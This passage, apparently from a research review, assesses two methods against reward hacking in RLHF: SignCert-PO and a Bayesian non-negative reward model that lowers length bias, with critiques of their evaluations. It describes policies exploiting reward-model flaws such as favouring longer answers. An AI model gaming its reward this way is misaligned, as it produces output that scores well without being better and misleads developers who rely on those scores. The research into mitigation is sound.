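The smallest policy gained the most, with its win rate rising from 21% to 60%. In that task, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50% under ordinary training but stayed near 60% with SignCert-PO. The final gold reward was also higher than the peak of the ordinary run, so stopping ordinary training at its best point would still have given a worse result. By contrast, the KL penalty in the experiments of Gao and colleagues only stopped the policy sooner. SignCert-PO still needs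 a KL penalty, though, and its gold reward also collapsed at β = 0.001.

The advantage shrank as the reward model's training data grew, and a competing method reached 78.3% on summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Ono and colleagues also used the gold judge's verdicts to choose the settings for every method. A developer would need many human evaluations to do the same. The method is designed for scores that a small change to the reward model would reverse, so it offers little protection against the reward model's confident mistakes.

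*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. The features and weights must be non-negative, both are treated as uncertain, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The aim is to make the score depend on a few meaningful features and not on accidental ones, such as length. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the method adds about 1.3% to the training time.

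The researchers tested for length bias on pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for the new one. But accuracy at picking the better answer rose only 2.7 points, from 33.6%, so the new model still did worse than guessing.

Duan and colleagues also report that in best-of-n sampling, their reward model stayed in line with a gold reward as KL divergence grew, while an ordinary reward model did not. In a blind test, two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from a policy trained with the new reward model and from the same language model before this training. They preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases and the original model in 31%, with the rest tied. Because the test did not include a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, it shows that the training helped,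 but not that the new reward model caused the improvement.
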